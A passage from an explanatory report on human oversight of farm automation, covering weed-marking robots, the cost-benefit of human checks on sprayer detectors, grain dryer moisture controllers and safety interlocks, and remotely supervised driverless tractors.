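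In the second stage, the software was to colour in the crop and the weeds and propose targets, which the worker could confirm, change or delete before the robot acted. In a possible third stage, the robot would decide the clear cases and send the worker only the ambiguous ones. The team tested the first stage as a complete system in the field in 2013 and showed that all its parts worked together.

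Whether the first stage could save labour depends on how long the worker needs for each image. Sellmann and colleagues put hand weeding within the rows at about 275 hours a hectare. If the rows are 75 cm apart, a hectare contains 13.3 km of row, and hand weeding takes 74 seconds a metre. That is slow enough to make a human decision on every weed practical. If each image covers 80 cm of row, which is the reach of the arm, the remote worker could spend almost a minute on it without needing more hours than hand weeding. At ten seconds an image, the worker would finish a hectare in about 46 hours, plus the time the robot needs for driving and stamping.

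The worker's inaction is also fairly harmless. If she leaves her desk or the connection drops, the robot presumably stands in the row until she can resume, and the carrots are unharmed. The team expected the mobile connection to fail occasionally and built the software to store images and marks. But she can't pull up a seedling she is unsure about to look at its root, and she sees only what the cameras show.

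### Putting a price on the human check

To find the best level of collaboration, Bechar, Edan and Meyer developed an objective function, a formula that gives the expected value of a system's performance from the properties of the human, the robot, the environment and the task. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2007), in *An objective function to evaluate performance of human-robot systems for target recognition*, expanded it to include operational costs. A simplified version, in notation chosen here for readability, is

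V = N·p·[h·B − (1 − h)·M] − N·(1 − p)·f·F − t·T − n·A

where

- N is the number of objects that could be targets, and p is the share that really are;
- h is the hit rate, the share of real targets that the system treats (the same thing as recall);
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that it treats by mistake;
- B is the benefit of a hit, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false detection;
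- t is the time the system takes and T the cost of that time;
- n is the number of objects treated and A the operating cost of each treatment.

The first term is the system's gain from real targets minus its loss from the ones it misses. The second is a penalty for treating harmless objects, and the last two are penalties for time and materials. A fuller version can also include a gain for correctly leaving a harmless object alone.

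The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that a detector treats, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of treated objects that are targets. If there are four harmless objects for every target, and a detector treats 20% of the harmless objects and 80% of the targets, half of the objects it treats are harmless.

Each level of collaboration has its own h, f and t. When a person checks a robot's suggestions, the hit rate is

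h = r·a + (1 − r)·m

where r is the robot's own hit rate, a is the share of its correct suggestions that the person approves, and m is the share of its misses that the person finds. As r approaches 1, the second part shrinks towards nothing, so even a person with excellent eyes can hardly add anything. The time she needs does not shrink in the same way.

### When checking pays

Suppose a robot sprayer meets 200 diseased bunches of grapes and 800 healthy ones. All the values in this example are invented. A hit is worth $0.20, a miss costs $0.30 and a false detection costs $0.05, including the pesticide. Only checking time is counted, at $36 an hour, or one cent a second. A person spends one second checking each of the 1,000 bunches. She approves every correct suggestion, finds three quarters of the robot's misses and rejects nine tenths of its false detections.

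A weak detector finds 80% of the diseased bunches and wrongly marks 20% of the healthy ones. A strong detector finds 98% and wrongly marks 1.25%.

| Arrangement | Hits | Misses | False detections | Value before time | Cost of checking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detector alone | 160 | 40 | 160 | $12.00 | $0 | $12.00 |
| Weak detector, person checks everything | 190 | 10 | 16 | $34.20 | $10.00 | $24.20 |
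| Strong detector alone | 196 | 4 | 10 | $37.50 | $0 | $37.50 |
| Strong detector, person checks everything | 199 | 1 | 1 | $39.45 | $10.00 | $29.45 |
| Strong detector, person checks 50 doubtful objects | 199 | 1 | 2 | $39.40 | $1.00 | $38.40 |

With the weak detector, the person's check is worth $12.20, which doubles the net value, and it would pay as long as she took less than 2.2 seconds per object. With the strong detector, the same check loses $8.05. To make it pay, she would have to decide in under 0.2 seconds per object, which no one can do.

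But if each missed bunch cost more than about $3, perhaps because it carried a disease that spreads through the vineyard, checking everything would pay even with the strong detector. A grower might therefore want a full check in the year a new disease reaches the district, but none in the years before.

In the last row of the table, the person spends two seconds on each of the 50 objects that the software has classed as doubtful, and corrects every error among them. These include three of the four misses and eight of the ten false detections. This arrangement has the highest net value in the table, but only because the software classed most of its errors as doubtful. If it were confidently wrong about two more of the misses, so that the person saw only one, the net value would fall to $37.40, slightly less than with no check. See & Spray's early failure to recognise velvetleaf among soybeans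 may have been a confident error of this kind, which a person reviewing only the doubtful cases would not see.

The function also gives the difference in dollars between requiring approval and allowing cancellation. If the person stops responding and the robot drives on, a system that needs her approval treats nothing and loses $60 on the 200 diseased bunches. A system that treats the detector's targets unless she cancels them earns what the detector earns alone, $12 or $37.50. Cancellation is clearly better on these numbers, but approval is better where a false detection is expensive or can't be undone. Adamides (2020), in *Heuristic Evaluation of the User Interface for a Semi-Autonomous Agricultural Robot Sprayer*, gives the example of a remotely operated pruning robot, whose cuts can't be undone like the "cut" command in a word processor can.

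### The person in the formula is too reliable

The worked example assumes that the person checks both detectors equally well, which is optimistic. The weak detector makes 200 errors in 1,000 objects, so one object in five needs a correction and she has a reason to look closely. The strong one makes only 14, so at one object a second, more than a minute passes on average between errors. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies to her too, and approving every box soon becomes the quickest way to get through the images.

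A designer also cannot measure how well people find targets by themselves and use that figure for m. Suggestions may change how people search, and in the Manitoba simulator people made more errors with them than with no help. A fair test of confirmation must therefore measure the person and the detector together and include images that the detector gets wrong. It must also measure the person's decision time, which strongly affects how such a system performs.

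The formula leaves out the value of the worker's marks as training data. In RemoteFarming.1, they were also used to train the weed classifier, so each decision could improve thousands of later ones. This benefit can justify a check that loses money today, at least while the classifier is still learning a crop. But the classifier can also learn the worker's mistakes. If she regularly mistakes one kind of weed seedling for a carrot, the software may learn to do the same and stop flagging it as a weed, and she would then see no prompt to reconsider.

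### A collaborative sprayer in practice

In *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer* (2017), Berenstein and Edan tested a robotic sprayer that works with a remote human operator on both detecting and spraying targets. With all its parts running together, the system cut the amount of sprayed material by 50%.

This is a substantial saving, but pesticide saved is a poor measure of a sprayer by itself, because every missed target also saves pesticide. Berenstein and Edan also considered true and false positive rates, and concluded that collaboration was feasible for the task, which is a weaker claim than saying it works better than a robot alone. According to Adamides, an earlier study by Berenstein and colleagues (2010) found that selective spraying by robot could save up to 30% of the pesticide while treating 90% of the grape clusters. The difference of 20 percentage points may not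 be due to the human operator, because the saving also depends on how much of the row is fruit and how wide each shot of spray is.

### What the remote operator needs to see

An operator can decide whether to spray a target only if she can identify it on the screen. Adamides and colleagues converted a four-wheeled robot into a vineyard sprayer and tested its screens and controls. An operator drives the robot along the row remotely. The robot can mark and spray grape clusters automatically or share those tasks with the operator.

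The first version, which farmers and agronomists tried, had no side view, and the operator lost a lot of time turning and zooming the single main camera. Sunlight made the laptop screen hard to read, and the gamepad worked only within Bluetooth range. The team added a camera high on the back of the robot, which shows obstacles around the wheels, and another on top of the spray nozzle. In his doctoral thesis, *User interfaces for human-robot interaction*, Adamides (2016) explains that the nozzle camera lets the operator identify the target accurately and then verify that the spray has reached it, a second check that See & Spray's maps do not offer.

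*HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer* (Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues, 2017) compared eight versions of the interface in the field. Each had one view or several, a computer screen or a head-mounted display, and a keyboard or a PlayStation 3 gamepad. Thirty people used all eight to drive the robot along a vineyard and spray grape clusters. The number and placement of the views mattered most. The choice between keyboard and gamepad affected some of the measures, while the choice of display affected only participants' perceived workload.

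With several camera views, people sprayed more of the clusters and had fewer collisions, but they took longer. *Design and development of a semi-autonomous agricultural vineyard sprayer* (Adamides, Katsanos and colleagues, 2017) describes this as more effective but less efficient. In the objective function, the extra cameras raise both h and t, so whether they are worth having depends on what a missed cluster costs compared with a minute of the operator's time. The reduction in collisions is a separate and probably better reason to have them, because the function has no term for driving into a vine or a person.

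The group also compared one camera with several in an earlier evaluation. Users again sprayed significantly more grapes and hit fewer obstacles with the extra cameras, but they did not rate the system as more usable.

A mouse and a digital pen were both more usable than a Wiimote, Nintendo's hand-held motion controller, for marking the clusters. That comparison was a laboratory simulation, without sun, dust or a moving robot. For driving, the keyboard was faster than the gamepad, and participants preferred it. The better devices in both comparisons were ordinary office equipment, which would suit an operator working indoors, away from the pesticide.

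### Faults in the interface

Adamides later reported how four usability experts judged the interface against a list of design principles. They controlled the robot remotely from a laboratory at the Hellenic Open University while it drove along indoor paths in Nicosia. They found 13 problems in the first version and rated nine of them 3 or higher on a scale where 5 means a catastrophe, such as danger to life. Problems with how the interface showed the robot's state were among the most severe, with an average rating of 4. An operator who is unsure whether the robot is waiting, moving or stuck can't tell whether she needs to intervene.

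A standard formula, which estimates the total number of problems from how many each expert finds, gave a total of 42. By that estimate, the four experts had found less than a third of them. Adamides nevertheless considered the system satisfactory. In the next version, which let the user mark targets by hand or leave this to a pattern-recognition algorithm, the experts found ten problems. That is an improvement, though experts in computing may overlook difficulties that a grower would quickly encounter.

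Adamides also classifies the human as a supervisor when the robot is autonomous, an operator when she drives it and a "teammate" when they share the work. The last label leaves open who decides when the two disagree about a cluster. He rates driving as highly critical, because the robot can harm bystanders, the vines or itself, and rates finding and spraying targets as low in criticality. By this ranking, an operator who concentrates on marking grapes while the robot moves is attending to the less dangerous task.

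### Current detectors

The case for having a person confirm every target depended on detectors missing many weeds, and commercial detectors have improved greatly. At its highest sensitivity, See & Spray missed no more than about 2% of any weed group in the dye tests, so in a field with 3,000 weeds an acre, perfect human checking could add at most about 60 hits an acre. At one second a weed, checking would take 50 minutes an acre. At a hypothetical wage of $36 an hour, that costs $30 an acre, or at least 50 cents for each additional weed hit, not counting the cost of the idle sprayer. An operator using a lower setting can catch more weeds far more cheaply by raising the sensitivity.

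The experiments still apply where their original conditions hold. Hand weeding in carrots leaves plenty of time for each decision. A detector that is new to a crop, or to a disease with few photographs to learn from, may be no better than the weak one in the example. A wrong decision may also cost so much that a grower would pay to have a person check every plant. No published field trial seems to compare a current weed or disease detector alone with the same detector when a person confirms its targets. Such a trial would need to count how many of the detector's high-confidence errors the person caught, because checking only the doubtful cases can't reveal them.

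## Automatic grain dryers

The operator of a continuous-flow grain dryer has far more time to decide than the operator of a spot sprayer, but after he changes the unload rate, an hour or more can pass before the grain at the outlet shows the full effect. In routine drying, he is therefore more likely to do harm by overriding too often than by overriding too late. In a fire he has only minutes to act, so dryers have interlocks that work without him.

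### How the dryer works

Wet grain enters at the top of the dryer and sinks slowly under its own weight. Fans blow air heated by a gas burner through the grain to remove water. In many dryers the grain then passes through a cooling section. At the bottom, rotating metering rolls release the grain onto a conveyor, and their speed sets the unload rate. A switch near the top starts the flow of more wet grain whenever the level drops.

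The time that one full load takes to pass through is the turnover time:

turnover time = grain in the dryer ÷ unload rate

Sukup's *T283 Full Heat Corn Drying Rate Chart* (2020) gives figures for a dryer that holds 770 bushels. With the rolls at full speed, the dryer discharges 3,080 bushels an hour and replaces all its grain in 15 minutes. At 10% of full speed, replacing the grain takes two and a half hours.

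The operator also sets the temperature of the drying air, mainly according to what the grain is for. Chief Industries' *Caldwell Dryer Operation Manual* (2019) recommends 220°F for yellow corn for feed and 180°F for corn for seed. A moisture controller can't make this choice, because grain can leave the dryer at the right moisture and still have heat damage. Prairie Agricultural Machinery Institute's *Moridge 8440 Grain Dryer* (1983), a test of a batch dryer, found that spring wheat lost a grade at the manufacturer's recommended air temperature of 290°F. Lowering the air temperature to 180°F, which also lowered the grain temperature, prevented the loss. But it reduced the dryer's capacity by 30 to 40% and raised fuel consumption by 10 to 20%, so an operator with trucks waiting has a reason to keep the temperature high.

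### Why corrections go wrong

Suppose an operator wants to dry corn from 20% moisture to 17% in the Sukup dryer, with air at 170°F. The chart's suggested starting unload rate is 25%, which gives a turnover time of one hour. After that hour, the corn comes out at 19%, which is 2 percentage points too wet. Sukup's rule is to cut the unload speed by 3% for each percentage point of excess moisture, so the operator should cut it by 6%, then wait at least a third of the turnover time before changing it again.

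Sukup doesn't specify whether the 6% means six points on the speed scale, from 25% to 19%, or 6% of the current speed, which would lower it only to 23.5%. The chart supports the first reading here. At 170°F it gives 25% for corn that enters at 20% moisture, 22% for corn at 21% and 20% for corn at 22%, so each extra point of moisture lowers the speed by two or three points. The rule works less well for very wet corn, because the suggested speed falls only from 13% to 12% between 28% and 30% moisture. An operator who cut the speed by six points there would nearly halve the flow and badly overdry the grain.

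In the example, the new speed of 19% lengthens the turnover time to 79 minutes. Grain that leaves ten minutes after the change has spent most of its time in the dryer at the old speed, so it is barely drier than before. The table shows what happens if the operator treats the next reading as the final result and applies the rule again. It assumes that three points of speed eventually change the moisture by one point and that the effect grows evenly over the turnover time, although real grain dries less evenly.

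| Time until the next reading | Moisture he reads | Further cut | New unload rate | Moisture it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 minutes (full turnover) | 17% | None | 19% | 17% |
| 26 minutes (a third of turnover) | 18.3% | 4 points | 15% | 15.7% |
| 10 minutes | 18.7% | 5 points | 14% | 15.3% |

An operator who waits only ten minutes takes the grain from 2 points too wet to 1.7 points too dry. He removes another 2% or so of the grain's weight as water, pays for the fuel to do it, and slows the dryer by a quarter in the middle of harvest. If he then speeds the rolls up just as impatiently, the grain will become too wet again.

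Sukup's minimum wait does not prevent this by itself. A reading of 18.3% after 26 minutes means the first correction is working and he should leave the dryer alone, but he can know this only if he has worked out what reading to expect. Chief Industries recommends waiting 30 minutes to an hour between changes and warns that frequent, abrupt changes can make it hard to find the best settings.

### An impatient controller

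USDA's 1972 bulletin *An Automatic Moisture Control for Continuous Grain Dryers* describes a prototype controller that engineers at Purdue University built and tested. They gave two hours as a common drying time and argued that accurate manual control needs more persistent attention than an attendant can usually give.

The prototype measured the moisture of the grain below the heated section and adjusted the unload rate in two ways. Proportional action changed the rate according to the size of the current error. Reset action kept changing it until no error remained, which removes small, lasting errors. If reset action is too fast, however, it adds new corrections while the effects of earlier ones are still moving down the column.

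The team tried three combinations of settings on a small laboratory dryer, with a target moisture of 15%. The standard deviation in the table measures how far moisture typically differed from its average.

| Reset setting | Standard deviation of grain going in | Average moisture after heating | Standard deviation after heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 points | 14.97% | 0.54 points |
| 0.04 | 0.56 points | 15.44% | 0.50 points |
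| 1.00 | 0.35 points | 14.97% | 2.10 points |

With the fastest reset, the grain's moisture was six times as variable when it left the heated section as when it entered. The proportional setting also differed between the tests, but the team attributed the swings to the reset action. The average moisture was still almost exactly on target, so an operator who checked only the average for a full bin would have seen nothing wrong, although some of the grain was too wet to store safely and some had taken extra fuel to dry.

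The controller did better on a full-size dryer. In the three tests that the team considered closest to normal use, the final moisture had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.56 points. When the incoming grain switched between 25% and 20% moisture every 100 bushels, the standard deviation was 1.89 points after heating, but the grain then mixed in the cooling section, which reduced it to 0.84. All twelve tests used the automatic controller, so they don't show whether an attendant would have done better or worse, or whether automatic control saved fuel.

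In computer simulations, the controller settings that worked best under one set of conditions were never the best under another, and were sometimes unstable, so the operator would have to readjust the controller after any major change in airflow or air temperature. He would need to understand how the controller set the unload rate, even though he would no longer have to set it himself every time.

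The team also simulated a controller that measured the moisture of the incoming grain, so that it could respond to a change in moisture before that grain reached the outlet. It performed only slightly better than one that measured the outgoing grain alone, but manufacturers have since adopted such sensors. When incoming moisture jumps, the Vision controller from Grain Systems starts slowing the rolls immediately. It slows them gradually, because an abrupt change would keep the drier grain already in the column in the heat too long. The operator can switch this sensor off.

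### Handing the dryer over

A controller starts from the dryer's current state, so the operator first has to run the dryer well by hand. On the Vision controller, he sets a speed, waits at least 30 minutes and checks that the moisture is consistent. If it isn't, he adjusts the speed and waits again. He switches to automatic only when the grain is coming out at the moisture he wants, since that state becomes the reference. The controller then has a 30-minute learning period before it makes any adjustments. An operator who walks away at once may not realise that nothing is correcting the moisture during this period, even though the switch points to "AUTO".

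Other Grain Systems controllers also carry the manual speed over into automatic mode. Grain Systems' *How the Controller Works* says the controller starts with too little information about the grain already in the dryer, so the manual speed largely determines how the first load dries. After that, the controller varies the unload rate between upper and lower limits that the operator can change. In GSI's *PNEG-1707 Operation Manual*, the automatic rate varies around the manual rate in use at the time of the switch to automatic. After a long drying run, the operator can look up the last rate in the dryer's records and restart from there.

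A poor handover to automatic control can leave grain too dry, as the first Purdue test showed. The engineers estimated the drying time, ran 200 bushels through and then switched to automatic. Their estimate was off, and the reset action corrected the error only slowly, so the grain averaged 13.67% moisture after heating instead of the target 15%. The engineers changed the procedure for the remaining tests.

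Chief Industries sells its dryers with an optional controller from DryerMaster, which uses a model of the dryer to predict the outlet moisture. The operator runs the dryer by hand for about an hour, then starts calibrating the moisture sensors. A "Ready" light comes on once the controller has collected enough data, which takes one or two full loads. Before handing over control, the operator should compare the controller's suggested unload rate with the current one, so that he can reject a bad suggestion before it affects any grain. For a new installation, Chief Industries advises waiting until the first 24 hours of operation have confirmed the figures. A supervisor can also enable a fast start that skips the wait for the light, though the manual warns that the controller may then lack the information to set the right rate.

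### Limits that protect and limits that bind

The operator of a Chief dryer also sets a minimum and a maximum discharge speed. The minimum keeps the controller from slowing the rolls so much that the grain overheats, and the maximum keeps it from sending out more grain than the downstream conveyors can carry. Both settings also limit the damage a faulty moisture sensor can do.

But tight limits can also prevent a correct response. Sukup's chart for drying at 170°F gives an unload rate of 25% for corn entering at 20% moisture and 15% for corn at 26%. If the operator has set a minimum of 20% and a load of the wetter corn arrives, the controller can slow the rolls only to 20% instead of 15%, and the corn will come out too wet. The operator has to decide in advance which error he would rather risk, as the operator of a spot sprayer does when choosing between broadcast and shut-off.

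Grain Systems' hourly adjustment of the middle setpoint also moves the limits on either side of it. In the company's example, the dryer is controlled by grain temperature, which rises as the grain dries. If the rolls have run at their fastest setting of 62% for an hour, 62% becomes the new middle speed and the fastest becomes 74%. This helps when the operator chose too low a speed in the morning. But if a faulty sensor makes the grain seem hotter than it is, the same feature lets the controller discharge wet grain faster every hour.

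### The sensor and the bench tester

An operator decides whether to trust the controller by comparing its moisture sensor with a bench tester. According to Chief Industries, each has an error of about 0.2 points either way, so the two can differ by 0.4 points and still be working acceptably. Sukup requires the corn to be within 0.5 points of the target before the switch to automatic, which is therefore about as strict as the instruments' accuracy allows.

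The sensor and the bench tester also measure different samples. The DryerMaster sensor measures about 7 litres of grain, while a bench tester usually takes less than 250 grams, and grain from different columns of the dryer varies. The operator should press a sampling button, collect several small samples during the 30 seconds while its light flashes, mix them, and average at least three tests. If the result is more than a point away from the sensor's reading, the operator should take a second sample before entering a result. Otherwise, one careless sample can shift the calibration and every unload rate the controller sets afterwards.

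The USDA bulletin cites earlier work in which electrical moisture meters misread recently dried grain because the outside of each kernel is drier than the inside. Grain Systems recommends calibrating its sensor two or three times a day and cleaning the sampling box at the same time so that debris does not block the flow of grain past the sensor.

Oklahoma State University Extension's *Grain Handling Automation and Controls* says automatic dryer control is more accurate and requires less labour, attention and knowledge of moisture. It adds that highly automated facilities need people with different skills, but not necessarily fewer people. Operators still need to understand moisture to calibrate the sensor, and they need that knowledge even more if automatic control fails.

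### When automatic control drops out

If DryerMaster's "Ready" light goes out, the Chief dryer returns to manual control and keeps running at its last discharge speed. An alarm can cause this, as can an outlet moisture more than 2 points from the target or a model prediction more than 2 points from the measured moisture. It makes sense to stop relying on a model that no longer matches the dryer, but the operator can get control back when the grain is well off target, possibly after days of leaving the discharge speed to the controller. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants.

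Keeping the last unload speed is a reasonable fallback if the grain hasn't changed, but it may be the wrong speed if wetter corn has just arrived. The error is harder to see than a loss of automatic steering, which soon sends a tractor off its line, because the dryer keeps filling the bin as usual. At a 25% unload rate, Sukup's T283 would discharge 770 bushels of badly dried corn for each hour the error went unnoticed.

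Chief Industries offers remote monitoring that can email and text operators and lets them make some adjustments or shut the dryer down. But they can't take a grain sample by phone, so they may see an abnormal moisture reading without knowing whether the grain or the sensor is the cause. The company warns against leaving the dryer unattended for long periods, even under automatic control. University of Maryland Extension (2025) advises farmers not to leave a running dryer unattended, but acknowledges that this isn't always possible and suggests a monitor linked to a phone.

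A power cut resets the Chief dryer's initial settings, including the drying temperature, the temperature limits and the discharge limits. The operator has to enter them all again before the dryer will run, possibly at night and from memory.

### Interlocks

The worst likely result of overriding the moisture controller is badly dried grain, but defeating an interlock can start a fire or let one spread. The table lists some of the Chief dryer's protective functions and what the operator can do about each.

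| Condition | What the dryer does | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of airflow two seconds after the fans start | Stops the fans | Nothing on his own screens |
| Drying air above its limit | Stops everything, including the fans | The limit, usually 30 to 50°F above the drying temperature |
| Grain above its limit | Warns 10°F below the limit, then stops everything | The limit |
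| Burner lit but no unloading for five minutes | Shuts off the burner and cools the grain | He can resume unloading after a warning at four minutes |
| Chain that drives the metering rolls has stopped | Shuts down | He can disable the sensor |

The operator can't cancel a temperature shutdown while the dryer is too hot, but can weaken it beforehand by setting the limit too high. A separate controller inside the main panel has its own limit for the drying air, which gives some protection against this mistake.

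One passage in the manual bases the shutdown on the average of all the grain temperature probes, and another on any single probe. The difference matters because blocked grain often overheats in one spot. With six probes, a spot 60°F hotter than the rest raises the average by only 10°F. Operators who don't know which rule their dryer uses should watch the individual readings. Chief Industries cautions that the surrounding air also affects these readings, so they are only a rough guide to grain temperature.

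American workplace-safety rules require some of these functions. Clark (1991), writing for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), quotes the rule for dryers in which the burner's hot air passes directly through the grain. Automatic controls must shut off the fuel if the power or flame fails or if air stops moving through the exhaust fan, and must stop feeding grain into the dryer if the exhaust from the drying section gets too hot. Clark explains that stopping the grain also keeps burning material from reaching the storage bins. OSHA says these requirements apply only to grain elevators, the commercial sites that buy and store grain, so they probably do not cover a dryer beside a farmer's own bins.

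*Safe use of LP gas fired grain dryers*, from the insurer Grinnell Mutual, calls for temperature limits between the burner and the grain and where air leaves the heating and cooling sections. If either limit is exceeded, the dryer must cut the heat, stop the fans and the outflow of grain, and sound an alarm. Someone must then reset the safety controls by hand before the dryer can run again. According to Grain Systems' *PNEG-1707 User Manual*, the fan housing on a GSI dryer has a switch of this kind, which opens at 200°F. A manual reset delays drying, but it gives the operator a reason to look at the dryer before restarting it. If a grain column has overheated, Grain Systems tells the operator to feel the columns by hand to find the hot one and to check that its grain is moving.

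### Why people bypass safety devices

An interlock that stops the dryer unnecessarily gives the operator a reason to bypass it. During the 1983 test of the Moridge dryer, the airflow sensor could freeze shut in cold weather and keep the burner from starting. The dryer also gave no warning of a safety shutdown, so an operator might discover hours later that his grain was still wet. The institute recommended correcting both faults. The manufacturer replied that Canadian certification requirements made the sensor almost impossible to modify, and that it had received no reports of such shutdowns from the field. It was considering an optional warning system.

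Chief Industries provides a button that disables the broken-chain sensor if it trips needlessly or fails. The company advises against using the button in normal operation and tells the operator not to leave the dryer unattended while the sensor is off. This is a fair compromise, since an operator who has the button has less reason to bypass the sensor with wire. But the sensor detects stopped metering rolls, and the manual lists grain that has stopped moving as a possible cause of overheating. With the sensor disabled, the first warning may come from the temperature probes, after the grain is hot.

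Installers sometimes bypass signals as well. A light on the Chief display indicates that the downstream conveyors are running and that unloading is safe. If the conveyors lack suitable wiring, an installer may bridge the connection with a jumper, and the light then does not show whether the conveyors are running. Chief Industries tells operators to know their system before they trust it. Grain Systems' *Safety precautions* is stricter and forbids running the dryer with any safety device jumped or bypassed.

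An accident with a building furnace shows how bypassing a safety limit can lead to a fire. *Furnace ignites plastic components after a high limit switch was bypassed* (2021), by the Canadian safety regulator Technical Safety BC, describes a care home furnace that kept shutting down on its high-temperature limit. Somebody bypassed the limit, the furnace overheated, and a plastic tray caught fire. The regulator's *Incident Summary II 1139526 2021 (20647)* (2021) calls it "highly probable" that the bypass and an unknown fault in the furnace together caused the overheating. The repeated shutdowns were probably a symptom of that fault. A grain dryer operator who dismisses a shutdown as a nuisance could make the same mistake with several hundred bushels of combustible grain around the burner.

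### What causes dryer fires

Trade publications emphasise poor cleaning and inadequate training as causes of dryer fires. NGFA's *Preventing Dryer Fires*, from the American grain trade association, lists blocked grain flow, poor maintenance, inadequate training and supervision, and excessive temperatures. Grainnet's *Grain Dryer Safety*, by the safety director of a Missouri grain company, lists the three most common causes as training, maintenance, and start-up or shutdown procedures. Schafer, in *Grain dryer cleaning*, attributes more than 90% of dryer fires to improper maintenance and overdue cleaning. Such a round figure from the trade press calls for some caution, but all three sources cite maintenance as a cause.

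None of these lists includes bypassed safety devices as a separate cause. Some cases may be counted under poor training or maintenance, so the omission is only weak evidence that bypassing is rare. The main argument for leaving interlocks alone is that they detect blocked grain and excessive heat, which are both on the lists.

Dirt can also impair the protection itself. Grinnell Mutual names the build-up of fine grain particles near the burner as a leading cause of fires, and says the particles can reduce airflow and make sensors work improperly. An operator who postpones cleaning therefore makes a fire more likely and may make its detection less reliable. According to NGFA, manufacturers typically recommend cleaning after every 24 hours of operation, and every 12 hours is best practice. The dryer has to cool before anyone enters it, so each cleaning interrupts drying when the farm can least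 spare the time. Grainnet's *Grain Dryer Fires* (2020) recommends inspecting the emergency controls during the season as well.

Haste also contributes to fires. In Mississippi State University Extension Service's *Drying grain can lead to bin fires*, safety specialist Herb Willcutt reported three fires in three weeks in Arkansas, where farmers were drying crops in bins after a wet harvest. He warned against rushing the drying and running burners too hot. Although he was describing bins with attached burners, operators of continuous-flow dryers face the same temptation to hurry.

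If the dryer catches fire, the operator has a few minutes to make decisions that the interlocks leave to him. Chief Industries tells him to turn off the fans at once if he sees smoke. Before unloading burning grain, he must disable the loading equipment, or the dryer will keep refilling as it empties. Grinnell Mutual wants the dryer to have a way to dump its contents outside, at a safe distance from buildings, because the normal conveyor could carry the fire to the bins. Nationwide's *preparing for grain dryer fires* recommends writing a fire plan beforehand with help from the local fire department.

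## Driverless tractors with a remote supervisor

A grain dryer stays in one place, so its operator can leave it for an hour, but a driverless tractor moves through fields that people and animals may enter. A remote supervisor is in charge of the tractor, follows it on a phone or a screen, responds to its requests and can stop or restart it. The supervisor may be in a combine two fields away, at home, or at a desk supervising several other tractors.

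### Stopping replaces taking over

A driver using automatic steering who sees a calf ahead can take the wheel, steer around it and carry on. A remote supervisor has no wheel, so in an emergency she can only stop the tractor. European machinery law calls her role a supervisory function, while California has long required an operator at the controls.

Restarting the tractor is a harder decision than stopping it, because the supervisor has to judge from pictures whether the way is clear. If she is wrong, she may send the tractor towards whatever made it stop. *Autonomous John Deere Tractor* (Progressive Farmer, 2022) gives the weight of Deere's 8R as 40,000 pounds.

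A remote supervisor can't prevent most collisions herself. She could easily need 15 seconds to notice an alert, take out her phone and open an app, and at 10 km/h the tractor covers 42 m in that time. The tractor therefore has to detect obstacles and stop by itself, and in practice she can decide what to do about an obstacle only after it has stopped.

### One obstacle alert on a Deere tractor

A farmer starting a job with the driverless 8R drives it to the field, selects the boundary and completes a set-up that can take 60 seconds, according to Mobility Engineering's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy*. He then leaves the cab and swipes across his phone to start the tractor. Suppose a plastic sheet blows in front of it half an hour later.

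1. Six stereo cameras, which together see all the way around the tractor, photograph the sheet and measure how far away it is.
2. A neural network classifies every pixel of the images in about 100 milliseconds. The tractor moves 28 cm in that time at 10 km/h.
3. The software finds an unknown object inside what Deere calls the safety bubble, and the tractor stops.
4. The tractor sends its images to the cloud, where several people review them independently. If all of them agree that it stopped for nothing, they restart it. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* puts the whole process at about 23 seconds.
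5. If the obstacle is real, the farmer receives a notification on his phone and can look at the images and live video.
6. He decides whether the tractor can continue or somebody has to go to the field.
7. If he allows it to continue, the tractor restarts.

The first people with authority over the restart are therefore reviewers whom the farmer has probably never met. Deere used SparkAI's review service for a few years and then bought the company. In *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller, 2023), Leifer, speaking for Deere, explains that the reviewers can clear a false alarm without notifying the farmer at the time, so as not to distract him. The farmer gets a report of the stops when the tractor has finished the field.

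Requiring unanimity is cautious, because one doubtful reviewer is enough to keep the tractor stopped. But the reviewers look at the same pictures, so dust that hides a person from one of them will probably hide that person from the others. Three reviewers who each wrongly cleared one real obstacle in a hundred would all clear only one in a million if their errors were independent, but shared errors would make that rate higher.

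The review also covers only errors that stop the tractor. If the network mistakes a person lying in the stubble for soil, the tractor doesn't stop, and neither the reviewers nor the farmer receives an image. A camera sprayer that misreads a sharp picture of a weed fails in the same way, but the farmer can find the surviving weeds later.

Deere's newer version of the system has 16 cameras on the cab roof, covering the tillage tool as well as the tractor (John Deere, 2025). TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, by the head of emerging technology in one of Deere's divisions, explains that the operator receives a notification about an obstacle, a machine fault or poor work, and can respond remotely. The article doesn't mention reviewers, so Deere may handle false alarms differently now.

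### Decisions by phone and decisions in the field

A supervisor can make a decision remotely if a camera or sensor gives her the information she needs and the machine can carry out the decision. Michael Porter, a manager at Deere, told AgriNews (2025) that farmers can adjust the tractor's speed or the tillage tool's setting after looking through the cameras. A supervisor can't fill a seed hopper or pull a branch out of a planter remotely.

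| Situation | What the supervisor can do remotely | What needs a person in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the job | Check the cameras and start | Bring the tractor by public road, set up the implement |
| Obstacle | Judge the images, allow or refuse a restart | Remove the obstacle |
| Poor work | Change speed, depth or seed rate | Clear a blockage, dig up seed to check its depth |
| Low seed or fuel | Send the tractor to a meeting point | Fill the hoppers and the tank |
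| End of the field | Allow it to cross to the next one | Finish the corners it could not reach |

The table combines functions of several systems, and not every tractor has all of them. It also leaves out the least certain case, in which the camera image seems clear enough to decide from but isn't. For example, tall weeds may hide a ditch that has washed out since the farmer mapped the field. Waiting for somebody to look before restarting the tractor delays work by perhaps half an hour, which is better than risking the tractor on a wrong guess.

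### A fleet in Florida and a kit for any farm

U.S. Sugar, which farms 255,000 acres in Florida, uses five driverless John Deere tractors to prepare and cultivate sugarcane fields. The tractors run day and night with software from Autonomous Solutions, a Utah company. One operator oversees several tractors at once from a central station, according to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). U.S. Sugar tested the system during an 18-month development phase and expects to extend it to all its land over the next decade.

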